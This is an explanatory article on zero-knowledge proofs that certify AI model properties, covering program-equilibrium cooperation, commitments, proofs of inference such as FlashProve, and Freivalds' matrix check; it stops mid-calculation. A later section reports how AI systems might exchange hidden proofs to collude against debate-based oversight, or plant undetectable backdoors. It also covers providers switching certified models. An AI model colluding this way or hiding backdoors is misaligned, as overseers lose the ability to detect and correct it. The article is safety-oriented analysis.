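# Zero-knowledge proofs of model properties as an alternative to proving model identity

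## Rewarding a known model and rewarding a proven property

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement about secret data is true, and it reveals nothing else about the data. Researchers now apply these proofs to machine learning, where the secret is usually a model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training produces and that determine the model's output. Owners keep weights secret for commercial and security reasons, but customers, regulators and the operators of other software agents want some assurance about a model before they rely on it.

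To get that assurance, they can ask which model they are dealing with, or ask for proof that the model, whichever it is, meets some condition. Game theorists encountered the same choice in a simpler setting, where two short programs must decide whether to cooperate.

### Cooperation between exact copies

The game is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. A player therefore gets more by defecting whatever the other does, with 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Two players who both reason this way get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the same structure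 in an ordinary trade. Bill and Rose each own a cap that the other would prefer. Each does better by keeping their own cap whatever the other does, but both would prefer a swap to no trade.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, let the players submit programs instead of moves. His example is a pair of programmers who must each decide whether to open private disk space to public use. A shared computer runs both programs, and each program can also read the other as a file, because a program is a piece of text as well as a set of instructions. That makes the following program possible, where P1 and P2 stand for the texts of the two programs:

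    IF P1 = P2 THEN cooperate
    ELSE defect

This is the clique program, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If both players submit it, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match and the remaining clique program defects. The most anyone can get against a defector is 1, so switching lowers that player's payoff by at least 2. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player can raise its own payoff by replacing only its own program.

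Mutual cooperation is only one of the equilibria. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, with a payoff of 1 each. Tennenholtz also proved that the same device supports every outcome the players can reach with independent strategies, randomised or not, provided each player gets at least what it could secure while the others punish it, which is 1 with the payoffs above. For example, two programs that each toss a coin to decide whether to cooperate, and that defect against any text but their own, give each player 2.25 on average, and neither player gains by switching to another program. But each outcome needs its own program text, and players who pick different texts punish each other.

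If one player's copy has even an extra space at the end of a line, the program behaves exactly as before, but the comparison fails, both programs defect, and each player gets 1 instead of 3. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) traced the clique program back to earlier work by Howard and McAfee and compared a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, called the equilibrium "fragile and unlikely to be realized in practice". This would happen constantly with AI models, because fixing a fault, training for another week or storing the weights at lower precision produces a different file.

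The clique program's strictness protects it from defectors. A one-byte change can turn a cooperator into a defector, and comparing files cannot distinguish that change from a stray space. Because the program rejects both, it never cooperates with a defector and so never scores 0. Barasz and colleagues call an agent with this guarantee unexploitable. They also considered replacing the single text with a list of approved programs, but found this still brittle. It takes the set of cooperators as given, and whoever draws up the list must check, outside the game, that every program on it would cooperate in return.

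An identity-keyed payoff is a reward that an agent gets only if its code or weights are identical to a specified program or file.

### Cooperation with anything that meets a condition

The alternative is a rule such as "cooperate with any program that satisfies φ", where φ is a predicate, a condition precise enough for a computer to evaluate as true or false. The reward becomes a property-keyed payoff, open to any agent whose code or weights satisfy φ. The clique program is the limiting case in which φ is "equals this file". A looser φ can admit both the copy with the extra space and a program that a stranger wrote in another language.

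The protection the rule gives depends entirely on φ. Suppose φ is "answers at least 90 of these 100 arithmetic questions correctly". A program can pass that test and still defect, in which case a player who cooperated because φ was proven gets 0. For the rule to be as safe as the clique program, φ has to imply that the other program cooperates with players who use the rule. That condition is circular, but Barasz and colleagues showed that agents which look for proofs about each other's source code can resolve the circularity. Outside the Prisoner's Dilemma, the relevant φ may have nothing to do with reciprocity. An insurer's customers, for example, would care whether its model judges claims accurately.

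Someone has to write down the property φ before anyone can reward a program for satisfying it. The party giving the reward then needs evidence that the hidden program satisfies φ, and further evidence that this program is the one acting.

Some conditions are easy to write. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, give several from earlier work on the certification of hidden models. For accuracy, take a test set S of n examples, each an input x with its correct label y, and a model h. The predicate is

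    f(h, S) = 1  if and only if  (number of examples in S where h(x) ≠ y) / n ≤ t

With 1,000 examples and a threshold t of 0.05, the model passes if it gets at most 50 wrong. For one kind of fairness, the predicate limits how much the share of favourable decisions can differ between two groups. For training, the predicate requires h to be exactly what a stated procedure produces from a stated dataset.

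No comparable formula exists for "honest" or "safe", so anyone who wants those qualities has to settle for a measurable substitute. Even accuracy is less simple than the formula suggests. Luck and colleagues built models that scored over 99% on a test set known in advance but below 30% on fresh examples from the same source. The predicate was true of those models, but it covered only the 1,000 examples (or however many the auditor chose), and the auditor cared about all the others.

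### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

For the evidence, cryptographers have two tools. A commitment is a short value that fixes a secret file so that its owner cannot swap it later, without revealing it. The owner computes

    c = Commit(m; ρ)

from the file m and a random number ρ, and publishes c. Luck and colleagues require two things of the scheme. It must be hiding: c gives away nothing about m. It must also be binding: nobody can feasibly open the same c to two different files.

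The random number prevents anyone with a candidate file from checking whether it matches c, as they could if c were a plain fingerprint of the file. Because the number is fresh each time, two commitments to the same file look unrelated. A party that sees only c therefore cannot recognise a model it already knows, or one it saw earlier under another commitment. The clique program cannot make its comparison on such values without some further proof.

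In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover holds the secret and makes the proof, and a verifier checks it. For example, Anna wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls that look identical to him differ in colour. He puts them behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, shows them again and asks her whether he did. They repeat this twenty times.

If the colours differ, Anna answers correctly every time. This is completeness, which means that an honest prover with a true statement always convinces the verifier. If the balls are the same colour, she can only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly twenty times is 1 in 2²⁰, about one in a million. This is soundness, which means that a false statement passes only with negligible probability, and the friend can make that probability as small as he likes by adding rounds. The third property is zero knowledge. The friend did the swapping,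 so he already knew the right answer in every round. He learns from Anna's answers only that she can see a difference, not which ball is red.

For a model, the public part of the statement is the commitment c and the predicate φ. The secret part, which cryptographers call the witness, is the weights and the random number ρ. The proof shows that the weights and ρ together open c, and that φ is true of the weights. Luck and colleagues ask for a stronger form, knowledge soundness, under which a prover who convinces the verifier must possess such a witness. This matters because, under some commitment schemes, almost any file could in principle have produced a given c, and the owner is held to one file only by the difficulty of finding a second opening. The claim that some file opens c and satisfies φ would then be true of nearly every c, so the verifier needs to know that the prover holds such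 a file.

Anna's friend cannot use the session to convince anyone else, because the two of them could have staged it. Verifiers who were absent need a non-interactive proof, a file that the prover computes once and anyone can check later. The best-known family, zkSNARKs, produces short proofs that are quick to check. In the workflow in Luck and colleagues' paper, the model's provider instead runs the proof with an auditor, who may then sign the commitment. A customer who accepts the signature has to trust the auditor. Checking a non-interactive proof requires much less trust, only in the cryptographic assumptions and the checking software.

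### Identity, execution and property

A verified zero-knowledge proof about a model can support at least three statements. In the table, W stands for the hidden weights and c for the commitment to them.

| Statement | What the proof establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: "this is model M" | W equals a file that the verifier can name or look up | Whether M has any desirable property |
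| Execution: "this output came from the committed model" | Running W on input x gives output y | Which model W is, and what it does on other inputs |
| Property: "the committed model satisfies φ" | φ is true of W | Which model W is, and whether W produced any output that the verifier has seen |

Zero-knowledge proofs can also be used to prove an agent's identity rather than its properties. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one agent buying a laptop from another, where each needs to know that the other is the agent it expects. The system derives an agent's identifier from a commitment to its program code, a hash of its configuration, its owner's identifier and a readable name, and records the identifier on a blockchain. When the agent acts, it supplies a proof that the running code matches the recorded commitment. The owner can keep the details of the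 program private but cannot substitute another program undetected.

That proof shows a merchant that the registered program ran, but not whether the program deals fairly. The owner can attach credentials about the agent's capabilities or harmlessness, but these are signed claims, only as trustworthy as the signer. The proof also doesn't cover the language model. Lin and colleagues' agent sends its questions to a remote service and proves that the answers came from that service's authenticated server. The merchant still cannot tell which weights the server used.

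Proofs of execution address this gap. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from running that model on a given input. Such a proof is called a proof of inference. It rules out a cheaper or altered substitute, but it ties the response only to the commitment c. The verifier can name the model only if someone opens c, which reveals nothing new when the weights are already public, or if the verifier believes the provider about what c contains.

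South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) gave an early example of the property statement. They proved that a model with fixed, private weights reached a stated performance or fairness score on public inputs. A verified proof that the model behind a given commitment satisfies a predicate such as this is a property certificate. To produce one, their prover runs the committed model on every item of the dataset, proves each output, and combines the proofs into one checkable package. This works because the dataset is finite. A predicate about every possible input needs a different kind of proof, since nobody can run the model on all of them.

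### Two proofs against one commitment

A property certificate alone does not justify a reward, because the owner could certify a well-behaved model and then use another to do the work. Luck and colleagues discuss this as model switching, using the example of an insurance company whose customers want to know that an accurate model decides their claims. The remedy has two linked steps.

First, the company publishes a commitment c to its model and proves to an auditor that the model behind c satisfies the accuracy predicate. Each customer who submits a claim then receives the decision y and a proof that the model behind the audited c computed y from that customer's input. If the company switches models after the audit, it can no longer produce the second proof.

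The customer needs both the certificate and the proof of inference. The certificate alone shows only that a good model exists, while the proof of inference alone shows that the company used the model it committed to, which may be a bad one. The verifier also has to check that the same commitment c appears in both, because otherwise the company could present valid proofs about two different models.

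The chain also has to cover whatever else shapes the output. An agent's instructions and settings can change its behavior as much as its weights can, and Lin and colleagues include hashes of both the code and the configuration in their identifier. If the certificate concerns the bare model and the deployed model runs under a hidden instruction to defect, both proofs can verify without making the customer any safer. Either φ has to hold under any instructions, or the commitment has to include the instructions, or the verifier has to receive them as part of the input.

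In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the chain creates a timing problem. A certificate can arrive before the game, but a proof of inference can exist only after the model has run, and by then the other player has already had to choose. A third party, or a program that both sides accept, therefore has to hold the stakes until each move has a valid proof, and treat a move without one as void. Tennenholtz's players do not have this problem because their shared computer reads and runs both programs. The timing is also easier when an agent wants access to a service, because the service can check the proof before acting on the request.

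Practitioners are now trying to build the second step. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ran a workshop on verification with the Center for AI Safety in May 2026. Its summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), describes proof of which model version is running as technically tractable and commercially useful. Such a proof would let an auditor check whether the running model is the one that third parties evaluated or a modified version to which the results no longer apply. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that Anthropic sees similar uses for FlashProve, its prototype for proofs of inference. Evaluators could confirm that the model they test is the one offered to the public, and regulators could require providers to serve only approved models. The proofs still take roughly 72 to 94 times the GPU time of ordinary serving,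 according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

Other methods can supply the same link but require different kinds of trust. The workshop summary discusses attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about which code it is running, so the verifier must trust the chip's designer and manufacturer. It also discusses recomputation, in which a checker runs the model again on recorded inputs and compares the outputs. This is difficult because the same model can give slightly different results when graphics processors add numbers in a different order. The checker also needs access to the weights, or to a trusted party who has it.

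Whatever method supplies the link, the verifier must track which commitment corresponds to the acting model, and this comparison is as strict as the clique program's. If the owner changes one byte of the weights, the old commitment c does not open to the new file, and the old certificate does not cover the model in use. Under an identity-keyed rule, every counterpart must then learn of the new file, decide whether to accept it and rewrite its own program or list. Under a property-keyed rule, the owner publishes a new commitment and proves φ again, and the counterparts keep applying the same rule, even though they have never seen the new model and could not recognise it.

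## Two agents that want to cooperate without showing their source code

When two players can read each other's source code, they can replace the clique program's comparison of texts with a proof about behavior. Barasz and colleagues called the simplest program of this kind FairBot. It receives the source code of an opponent X and follows this rule:

    IF there is a proof that X cooperates with FairBot
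    THEN cooperate
    ELSE defect

The proof must use the axioms of Peano Arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers. It can express claims about programs because logicians can code a program's text as a number and its execution as a calculation. If the theory is sound, meaning everything it proves is true, FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, so it never gets the payoff of 0.

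FairBot's behavior against simple opponents is easy to predict. It defects against a program that always defects, because there is no proof that the program will cooperate, and each player gets 1. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because there is a very short proof that the program will do so, and each player gets 3. Two FairBots also cooperate with each other, but this is harder to predict, because each cooperates only after finding a proof that the other will, and neither is instructed to go first. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, put a version of this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members, and about 95% of them expected the proof search to fail and the programs to defect.

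### How two FairBots reach cooperation

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P has a proof". Löb's theorem is then

    if "□P → P" has a proof, then P has a proof

The condition "□P → P" means that P is true if it has a proof. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates the strength of this condition with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open conjecture in mathematics. If someone proved that the hypothesis is true if provable, Löb's theorem would immediately give a proof of the hypothesis itself. Nobody can expect to prove the condition for most open questions, but it is easy to prove for FairBot because it follows from the program's own rule.

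Suppose two different programmers each write a FairBot. Let A be the statement "the first cooperates with the second" and B the statement "the second cooperates with the first". Barasz and colleagues' argument has five steps.

1. The second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the first one does, so □A → B. In the same way, □B → A. Anyone can read both facts off the code.
2. If both statements have proofs, both are therefore true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
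3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each half: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. This is the condition in Löb's theorem, with "A and B" in the place of P. So "A and B" has a proof, both FairBots find what they are looking for, and both cooperate.

The last step does most of the work, and the proof of Löb's theorem shows how it avoids an endless regress. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". Logicians have a standard method for building a sentence that refers to its own provability, and here they use it to build

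    Ψ: if Ψ has a proof, then P

Suppose Ψ has a proof. Checking a proof is a calculation, so there is also a proof that Ψ has a proof. Combining the two proofs gives a proof of P, and by step 4, P is true if it has a proof. So if Ψ has a proof, then P is true. This conditional is the sentence Ψ, so we have proved Ψ, and P follows. Neither program has to go first, because one finite sentence replaces the endless chain in which each program reasons about the other's reasoning.

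The result depends on which move requires a proof. Critch and colleagues also studied the reverse of FairBot, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. This program never defects against a cooperator, but two copies of it, given enough room to search, prove each other's defection by the same argument and both defect.

For several years nobody could prove what happens when FairBot meets this mirror image. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled the question for a proof system that treats the words "cooperate" and "defect" symmetrically. Swapping the two words everywhere turns each program into the other and each proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while its opponent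 cooperates and gets 0. Duclaux and colleagues verified their results in Lean, a programming language for checking mathematical proofs.

### Different programs and limited searches

The five-step argument uses only the fact that each FairBot cooperates when there is a proof that the other cooperates, so the two don't need to have the same text. One can be written in Python and the other in C++. They can even search for proofs in different formal systems, provided that both systems can prove everything provable in some common system that is strong enough for the argument.

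FairBot cooperates with programs that always cooperate, although defecting against them would earn it 5 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

As defined so far, neither program could run on a real computer. FairBot's rule depends on whether a proof of any length exists, and however long a search has gone without finding one, a longer proof might still exist. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, explicitly assumes that the agents have an oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether a statement has a proof.

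Critch removed the need for the oracle. His FairBot_k considers only proofs of up to k characters and defects if none of them works. One might doubt that a proof about two such searches could itself fit into k characters. It can, because the proof refers to the searches without carrying them out, and writing down the number k takes only about log k characters. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem concerns a statement p(k) for each k:

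    if there is a proof that, for every k,
       "p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters" implies p(k),
    then there is a proof of p(k) for every k above some threshold

This holds if f(k) grows faster than any multiple of log k, assuming that a proof about a proof is at most a constant factor longer than the original. If p(k) is "two copies of FairBot_k cooperate" and f(k) = k, the condition follows from the program's rule, so two FairBots with a large enough k cooperate.

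Critch extended the result to programs that are not copies of each other and have different search limits. He calls a program G-fair if it provably cooperates whenever there is a proof, within its length limit, that its opponent cooperates. G is an extra allowance added to that limit, and it grows with the length of the opponent's code. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate once both of their limits are above some threshold.

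When its limit on proof length is too small, FairBot_k misses some chances to cooperate but still can't be exploited. The mirror-image program can be exploited, because with a limit of ten characters it cooperates even with a program that always defects, since no proof of that defection is short enough.

Searching for a proof can also take too long. A program that tries every string in alphabetical order needs time exponential in the length of the proof, and even with an alphabet of two symbols there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 characters. Critch and colleagues point out that the programs can try a known proof first, which would let two FairBots finish in a fraction of a second. If someone else supplies the proof, the program only has to check it.

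A program with a limited proof search may be unable to prove that its opponent will cooperate, even when this is true and however the search is organised. Duclaux and colleagues describe an opponent that looks for a proof that it is facing one particular program, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. This opponent always cooperates with FairBot_k. To cooperate in return, FairBot_k must find a proof of at most k characters that a search through all proofs of up to k characters will fail. Whether a proof that short exists depends on an unsolved problem in logic.

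Language models now play games of this kind. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), each model submits a Python program that receives its opponent's source code as input, and some programs parse that code and adapt to it. Parsing an opponent's code is a weaker basis for trust than a proof of what the code will do, but both require the opponent to show its code.

### Why an agent would hide its code

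An agent that runs a company's computer network may sometimes receive extortion demands. Each refusal may harm the company, but a reputation for refusing brings fewer demands. The designers may still want an exception for emergencies. They might have the agent refuse when the threatened damage is below £1 million and pay when it is higher, reasoning that few criminals can mount so large a threat.

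This policy works only while the threshold is secret. A criminal who finds it in the code will threaten £1.1 million of damage. The agent does best if everyone believes that it never pays, but it can still pay in an emergency.

Other details are sensitive for similar reasons. An opponent that knows how much computation the agent spends on each decision can construct a situation slightly too complicated for the agent to handle well. Sharing the source code reveals all these details.

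Suppose this agent, A, wants to cooperate with another agent, B. B needs to know only whether A will cooperate, not A's threshold. If the results of earlier games were public under one-time identifiers, A could offer evidence of past cooperation by proving in zero knowledge that it owned the identifier attached to a cooperative result. B would learn nothing about A's other games. But A would choose which results to claim, and a record of cooperation does not bind it in the next game, so evidence from its code would be stronger.

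### An encrypted inspection in three messages

B can inspect A's code without seeing it by using fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. The output is also encrypted, and the key holder can decrypt it to get the same result as running the computation on the original data.

1. A encrypts its source code with its own secret key and sends the ciphertext to B.
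2. B has written a checking program that reads source code and outputs 1 if the code looks trustworthy and 0 if it does not, along with B's digital signature on that bit. B runs the program on the ciphertext. B cannot read the output, which is encrypted under A's key, so it sends the output to A.
3. A decrypts the output, confirms that it consists of a single bit and a signature, and sends it to B in readable form. B verifies the signature and learns the bit.

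The signature prevents A from lying about the result, because A cannot turn a signed 0 into a signed 1 without B's signing key. A inspects the format to protect itself, because B could otherwise write a "check" that outputs A's entire source code.

An implementation would also need an encryption scheme in which the ciphertext from B reveals nothing about the signing key inside B's program, since A holds the decryption key. B should sign a fresh session number together with the bit, since A could otherwise reuse a signed 1 from an earlier session. Many signature schemes allow many valid signatures for the same message, and B's program could leak parts of A's code through its choice among them, so A should insist on a scheme that gives each message exactly one valid signature.

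### The bit that B chooses

Even with these precautions, A can examine only the form of the answer. B wrote the checking program and ran it in private, so only B knows what it computed. Instead of testing for trustworthiness, B could test whether A would pay to prevent £1.1 million of damage. The output would still be a 0 or 1 with a valid signature, so A would decrypt it and send it back.

B needs only one bit to decide whether a particular threat is worth making, but with repeated runs B can find the threshold exactly. If the threshold is a whole number of pounds up to one million, B needs at most 20 runs, because each run can halve the remaining range and 2²⁰ is just over one million. Even if A allows each counterpart only one run, 20 counterparts working together could each ask for a different binary digit of the number.

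For this reason the protocol is not a zero-knowledge proof in the usual sense. B learns the answer to a question it chose, and A never learns what the question was.

### Proving a condition that both sides have agreed

The leak disappears if A does the proving and B has no secret part in the computation. A and B first agree openly on a predicate φ. A then commits to its source code and gives B a property certificate for φ. B cannot secretly include a question about extortion, because A has read φ and would refuse to prove a predicate that contained one. A also no longer needs to send its code anywhere, even encrypted.

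*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) develops this approach for sellers. A seller commits to hidden rules for a sale or auction and proves in zero knowledge that the rules have certain properties, for example that no buyer loses by taking part and that no buyer gains by misreporting what the item is worth to them. Details such as a price can stay hidden. The paper also notes that zero-knowledge proofs are hard to use in many possible applications because it is unclear what formal statement to prove.

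If φ describes behavior, A may need a formal proof about its own program, much like the one FairBot looks for. A can find that proof privately and then show in zero knowledge that it is valid. Cryptographers have built such protocols for restricted cases. For example, *Coinductive Proofs of Regular Expression Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2025) presents one for formal proofs that two text-matching patterns are equivalent. B then doesn't need to search for a proof, which removes the exponential computation on its side.

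In exchange, B gives up a private check that A could not prepare for. Once φ is public, A's designers can write code that satisfies φ but is untrustworthy in every way φ omits, much as Luck and colleagues trained models to do well on a known test set.

B also gives up a little certainty. Ilango's *Gödel in Cryptography* cites a classical result by Goldreich and Oren that zero-knowledge proofs must sacrifice perfect soundness, the guarantee that no proof of a false statement exists. FairBot never cooperates with a defector if its axioms are sound, but an agent that relies on an ordinary zero-knowledge proof can cooperate with one, though only with negligible probability.

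A's secret is not completely safe either. Suppose agents commonly ask each other to prove the predicate "never pays extortion". Every agent that satisfies it has a reason to supply the proof, so others will conclude that an agent that declines probably has a threshold. They can infer this even though the proof itself would reveal nothing else about the code. A's secrecy therefore depends partly on which predicates other agents come to expect it to prove.

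### Whether the inspected code is the code that acts

Neither the encrypted inspection nor an agreed predicate stops A from submitting an honest program and then using a different one to make its move. *Proof of Collusion*, Nisan Stiennon's online notes about cryptography and cooperation between AIs, gives an example in which an AI writes a program that cooperates if and only if its partner does, and presents it as its own source code. The partner cooperates, and the AI defects.

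Duclaux and colleagues proved a theorem about games in which each player can always replace its program with one that makes any move it likes, without changing the opponent's information. The outcomes in which both players use fixed programs and neither gains by switching are exactly those of the ordinary game in which both use fixed moves and neither gains by switching. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. Proofs about a submitted program therefore support no cooperation if the players can swap programs unnoticed.

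The two-step chain from the insurance example closes this gap within the game, as long as a third party holds the stakes and voids any move that lacks a valid proof.

The chain covers only actions for which someone demands a proof. A could cooperate in the game through its certified program and harm B through another program that nobody has checked. Stiennon suggests tying the agent itself to its stated code with secure enclaves, verified start-up software and audits of the factories that make the chips. This would cover more of what the agent does, but B would have to trust the hardware and its auditors.

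### The trouble with "cooperates with me"

A and B still have to choose φ. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, B's obvious candidate, "this program cooperates with me", which FairBot tries to prove, is a poor predicate for agents with hidden code because it is a statement about two programs. A would have to prove what its own program does when it meets B's, and if B's source code is also secret, A does not have the text that the proof would be about.

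Even if B revealed its code, A's proof that it cooperates with B would be useless to anyone else. Among 1,000 agents, each would have to prove that it cooperates with each of the other 999, for a total of 999,000 proofs. If each agent instead proved a property of its own program alone, only 1,000 proofs would be needed. Whenever one agent changed its code, it would have to issue 999 new proofs, and each of the other 999 agents would have to prove that it cooperates with the new version.

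One way to avoid this is to test every agent against the same public program. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates with X if and only if there is a proof that X cooperates with FairBot. Because FairBot's text is fixed and public, each agent would need to prove this only once. But a program that cooperates only with the exact text of FairBot, and defects against everything else, can exploit JustBot because it passes the test.

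Critch's G-fairness is a more promising model because it is a property of one program and still guarantees cooperation between any two programs that have it, once their search limits are large enough. But a G-fair program reads its opponent's code in order to look for a proof about it. With hidden code, it would have to accept a certificate instead. On paper, the predicate could describe how a program responds to such certificates:

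    φ: shown a valid proof that its opponent's committed
       program satisfies φ, this program cooperates

The definition refers to itself, but programmers have standard techniques for writing such conditions, and FairBot uses one of them. Each agent would prove φ once for its current code. When two certified agents met, they would exchange proofs, and each agent's code would then require it to cooperate. If each agent also had a rule to defect against anyone without a certificate, neither would cooperate with a program that was free to defect against it. The rest of the code, including any threshold for paying extortion, could stay secret.

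A programmer can satisfy φ with a short rule at the start of an otherwise secret program. Proving φ is much harder for a neural network that makes the decision itself, because φ covers every certificate the network might see. The agents would also have to agree on φ in advance. Two groups that used differently worded versions would defect against each other, as incompatible cliques do, unless their programs also accepted certificates for the other group's version. But groups can agree on one condition more easily than on one program, because they can publish the condition without exposing anybody's code.

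### Compact proofs and the risk of collusion

*Proof of Collusion* outlines how advanced AI systems might one day use such methods. Two systems negotiate the terms of their cooperation. Each then analyses its own neural network and produces a formal proof that it will keep its commitments. Such a proof would probably be enormous, so the system converts it into a probabilistically checkable proof, which lets the other system read a few randomly chosen bits and be confident that the whole proof is valid. Zero-knowledge techniques keep the details of the network hidden.

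The notes present this possibility mainly as a danger. Some proposals for supervising powerful AI rely on debate, in which two systems point out flaws in each other's arguments for a human judge. Debate works only if the systems do not collude. Training them to have different goals might not prevent collusion, because they could still prove to each other that they would follow a strategy that benefits both, while appearing to the judge to argue in earnest. The notes concede that their arguments are not watertight.

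Duclaux and colleagues studied a simple version of this problem, using mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma to represent collusion. They took eight short programs and varied how much each could learn about which of the eight it was facing, from nothing (0) to the opponent's exact identity (1). In one set of simulations, a program cooperated only if it assigned at least 80% probability to its opponent being one it would cooperate with under full information. At an information level of 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty cooperated only at level 1.

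The experiment used toy programs, and Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that these are far from large neural networks. They suggest that designers of oversight systems should control what AI agents can learn about one another. Property certificates would make this harder. The experiment's scale measures how much an agent knows about its opponent's identity, but a certificate could prove that the opponent will cooperate while revealing almost nothing about that identity. An overseer who concealed which models were taking part would therefore also have to stop them from exchanging certificates.

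The scheme also faces technical obstacles. *Proof of Collusion* points out that an AI could plant a backdoor in its own network that no other system could feasibly detect, and that would make it break its commitments only under particular conditions. A valid proof that covered those conditions would rule this out, but nobody can yet produce such proofs for large networks. A sceptical reply to the notes predicts that formal verification of neural networks will be extremely hard, and will arrive only after the most dangerous period of AI development has passed. It adds that if verification did become practical at scale, people could use it to check the safety of AI systems, which would make collusion between them easier to prevent.

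## FlashProve: proving that a committed model wrote a reply

Researchers can now prove that a particular neural network produced a particular reply, for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Because this claim concerns one finite calculation, it is easier to prove than a claim about how a large network will behave in general, which nobody can yet prove. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source research prototype for proofs of inference, which show that a model produced a given reply. Its Frontier Red Team built the system with researchers from EPFL (the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne), MIT and StarkWare, a company that makes cryptographic proofs for blockchains. A customer who has the question, the reply and the commitment to the model can check a FlashProve proof on an ordinary processor.

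### A calculation with one right answer

A language model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To choose the next token, it turns the text so far into lists of numbers, multiplies them by one weight matrix after another with simpler functions in between, and ends with a score for every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding picks the highest-scoring token. Most chatbots instead draw the token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. The model then adds the token to the text and repeats the calculation.

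A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer, but an ordinary language model's calculation doesn't have one. It uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each step, so the order of additions can change the result. If a computer keeps three digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because rounding removes each 4 in turn, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. On a GPU, the order depends on the software and on how many requests the GPU is handling together, so the model's scores for possible next tokens can vary slightly. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper about another proof system for language models, points out that one changed token changes every token after it.

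The provider therefore converts the model to an integer version, which stores each weight as a whole number with a known scale. With a scale of 1/128, for example, the weight 0.7312 becomes 94, because 94/128 is about 0.734. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, and a fixed rule determines how every remaining step is rounded. Two machines that run the integer version on the same text therefore always get the same scores.

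In both FlashProve and Sable, the provider then commits to the integer weights with a Merkle tree. The software divides the data into blocks, computes a short fingerprint of each block, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until only one is left. Changing any block changes the final fingerprint. Before building the tree, both systems expand the weights into a longer list with an error-correcting code, so altering one weight alters much of the list. A verifier can then detect the change by checking a few random positions.

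### Catching a false matrix product

Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication. A verifier could repeat it, but only with the weights and a powerful computer. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper check. Let A hold the numbers computed from the text so far, and let B hold the weights:

    A = | 1  2 |      B = | 5  6 |      A × B = | 19  22 |
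        | 3  4 |          | 7  8 |              | 43  50 |

Suppose the prover claims that the product is

    C = | 19  22 |
        | 43  51 |

The verifier picks a random vector, say r = (3, 5), and multiplies both sides of the claim by it:

    B r    = (5×3 + 6×5,   7×3 + 8×5)   = (45, 61)
    A(B r) = (1×45 + 2×61, 3×45 + 4×61) = (167, 379)
    C r    = (19×3 + 22×5, 43×3 + 51×5) = (167, 384)

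If C were the true product, the last two lines would agree. They differ by 5, which is the error of 1 in C times the second number in r. The check would have missed this error only if the second number in r had been 0.

Other false products can slip through for other choices of r, but never for many. If the errors in one row of C are d₁ and d₂, the check misses them only when

    d₁r₁ + d₂r₂ = 0

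If d₂ is not 0, at most one value of r₂ satisfies this for any given r₁. A verifier who draws r₂ at random from p possible values therefore misses the error with probability at most 1/p. FlashProve calculates with remainders after division by a 64-bit prime number, which gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values. The check is also much faster than multiplying the matrices. For two matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the check's three matrix-vector products take 75 million individual multiplications, while multiplying the matrices in the usual way takes 125 billion.

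The prover must not know r in advance. A prover who knew that r would be (3, 5) could change the second row of the true product from (43, 50) to (48, 47). The errors are then +5 and −3, and 5×3 − 3×5 = 0, so the false product passes the check.

### Checking the product without the weights

The verifier above still needed B, which holds the secret weights. Sable avoids this with a technique called the sumcheck protocol, which zkLLM, a system from 2024, had also used. The verifier first combines the rows with a second random vector, s = (2, 1), so that the whole claim becomes a single number:

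    s A         = (2×1 + 1×3, 2×2 + 1×4) = (5, 8)
    (s A)·(B r) = 5×45 + 8×61 = 713
    s (C r)     = 2×167 + 1×384 = 718

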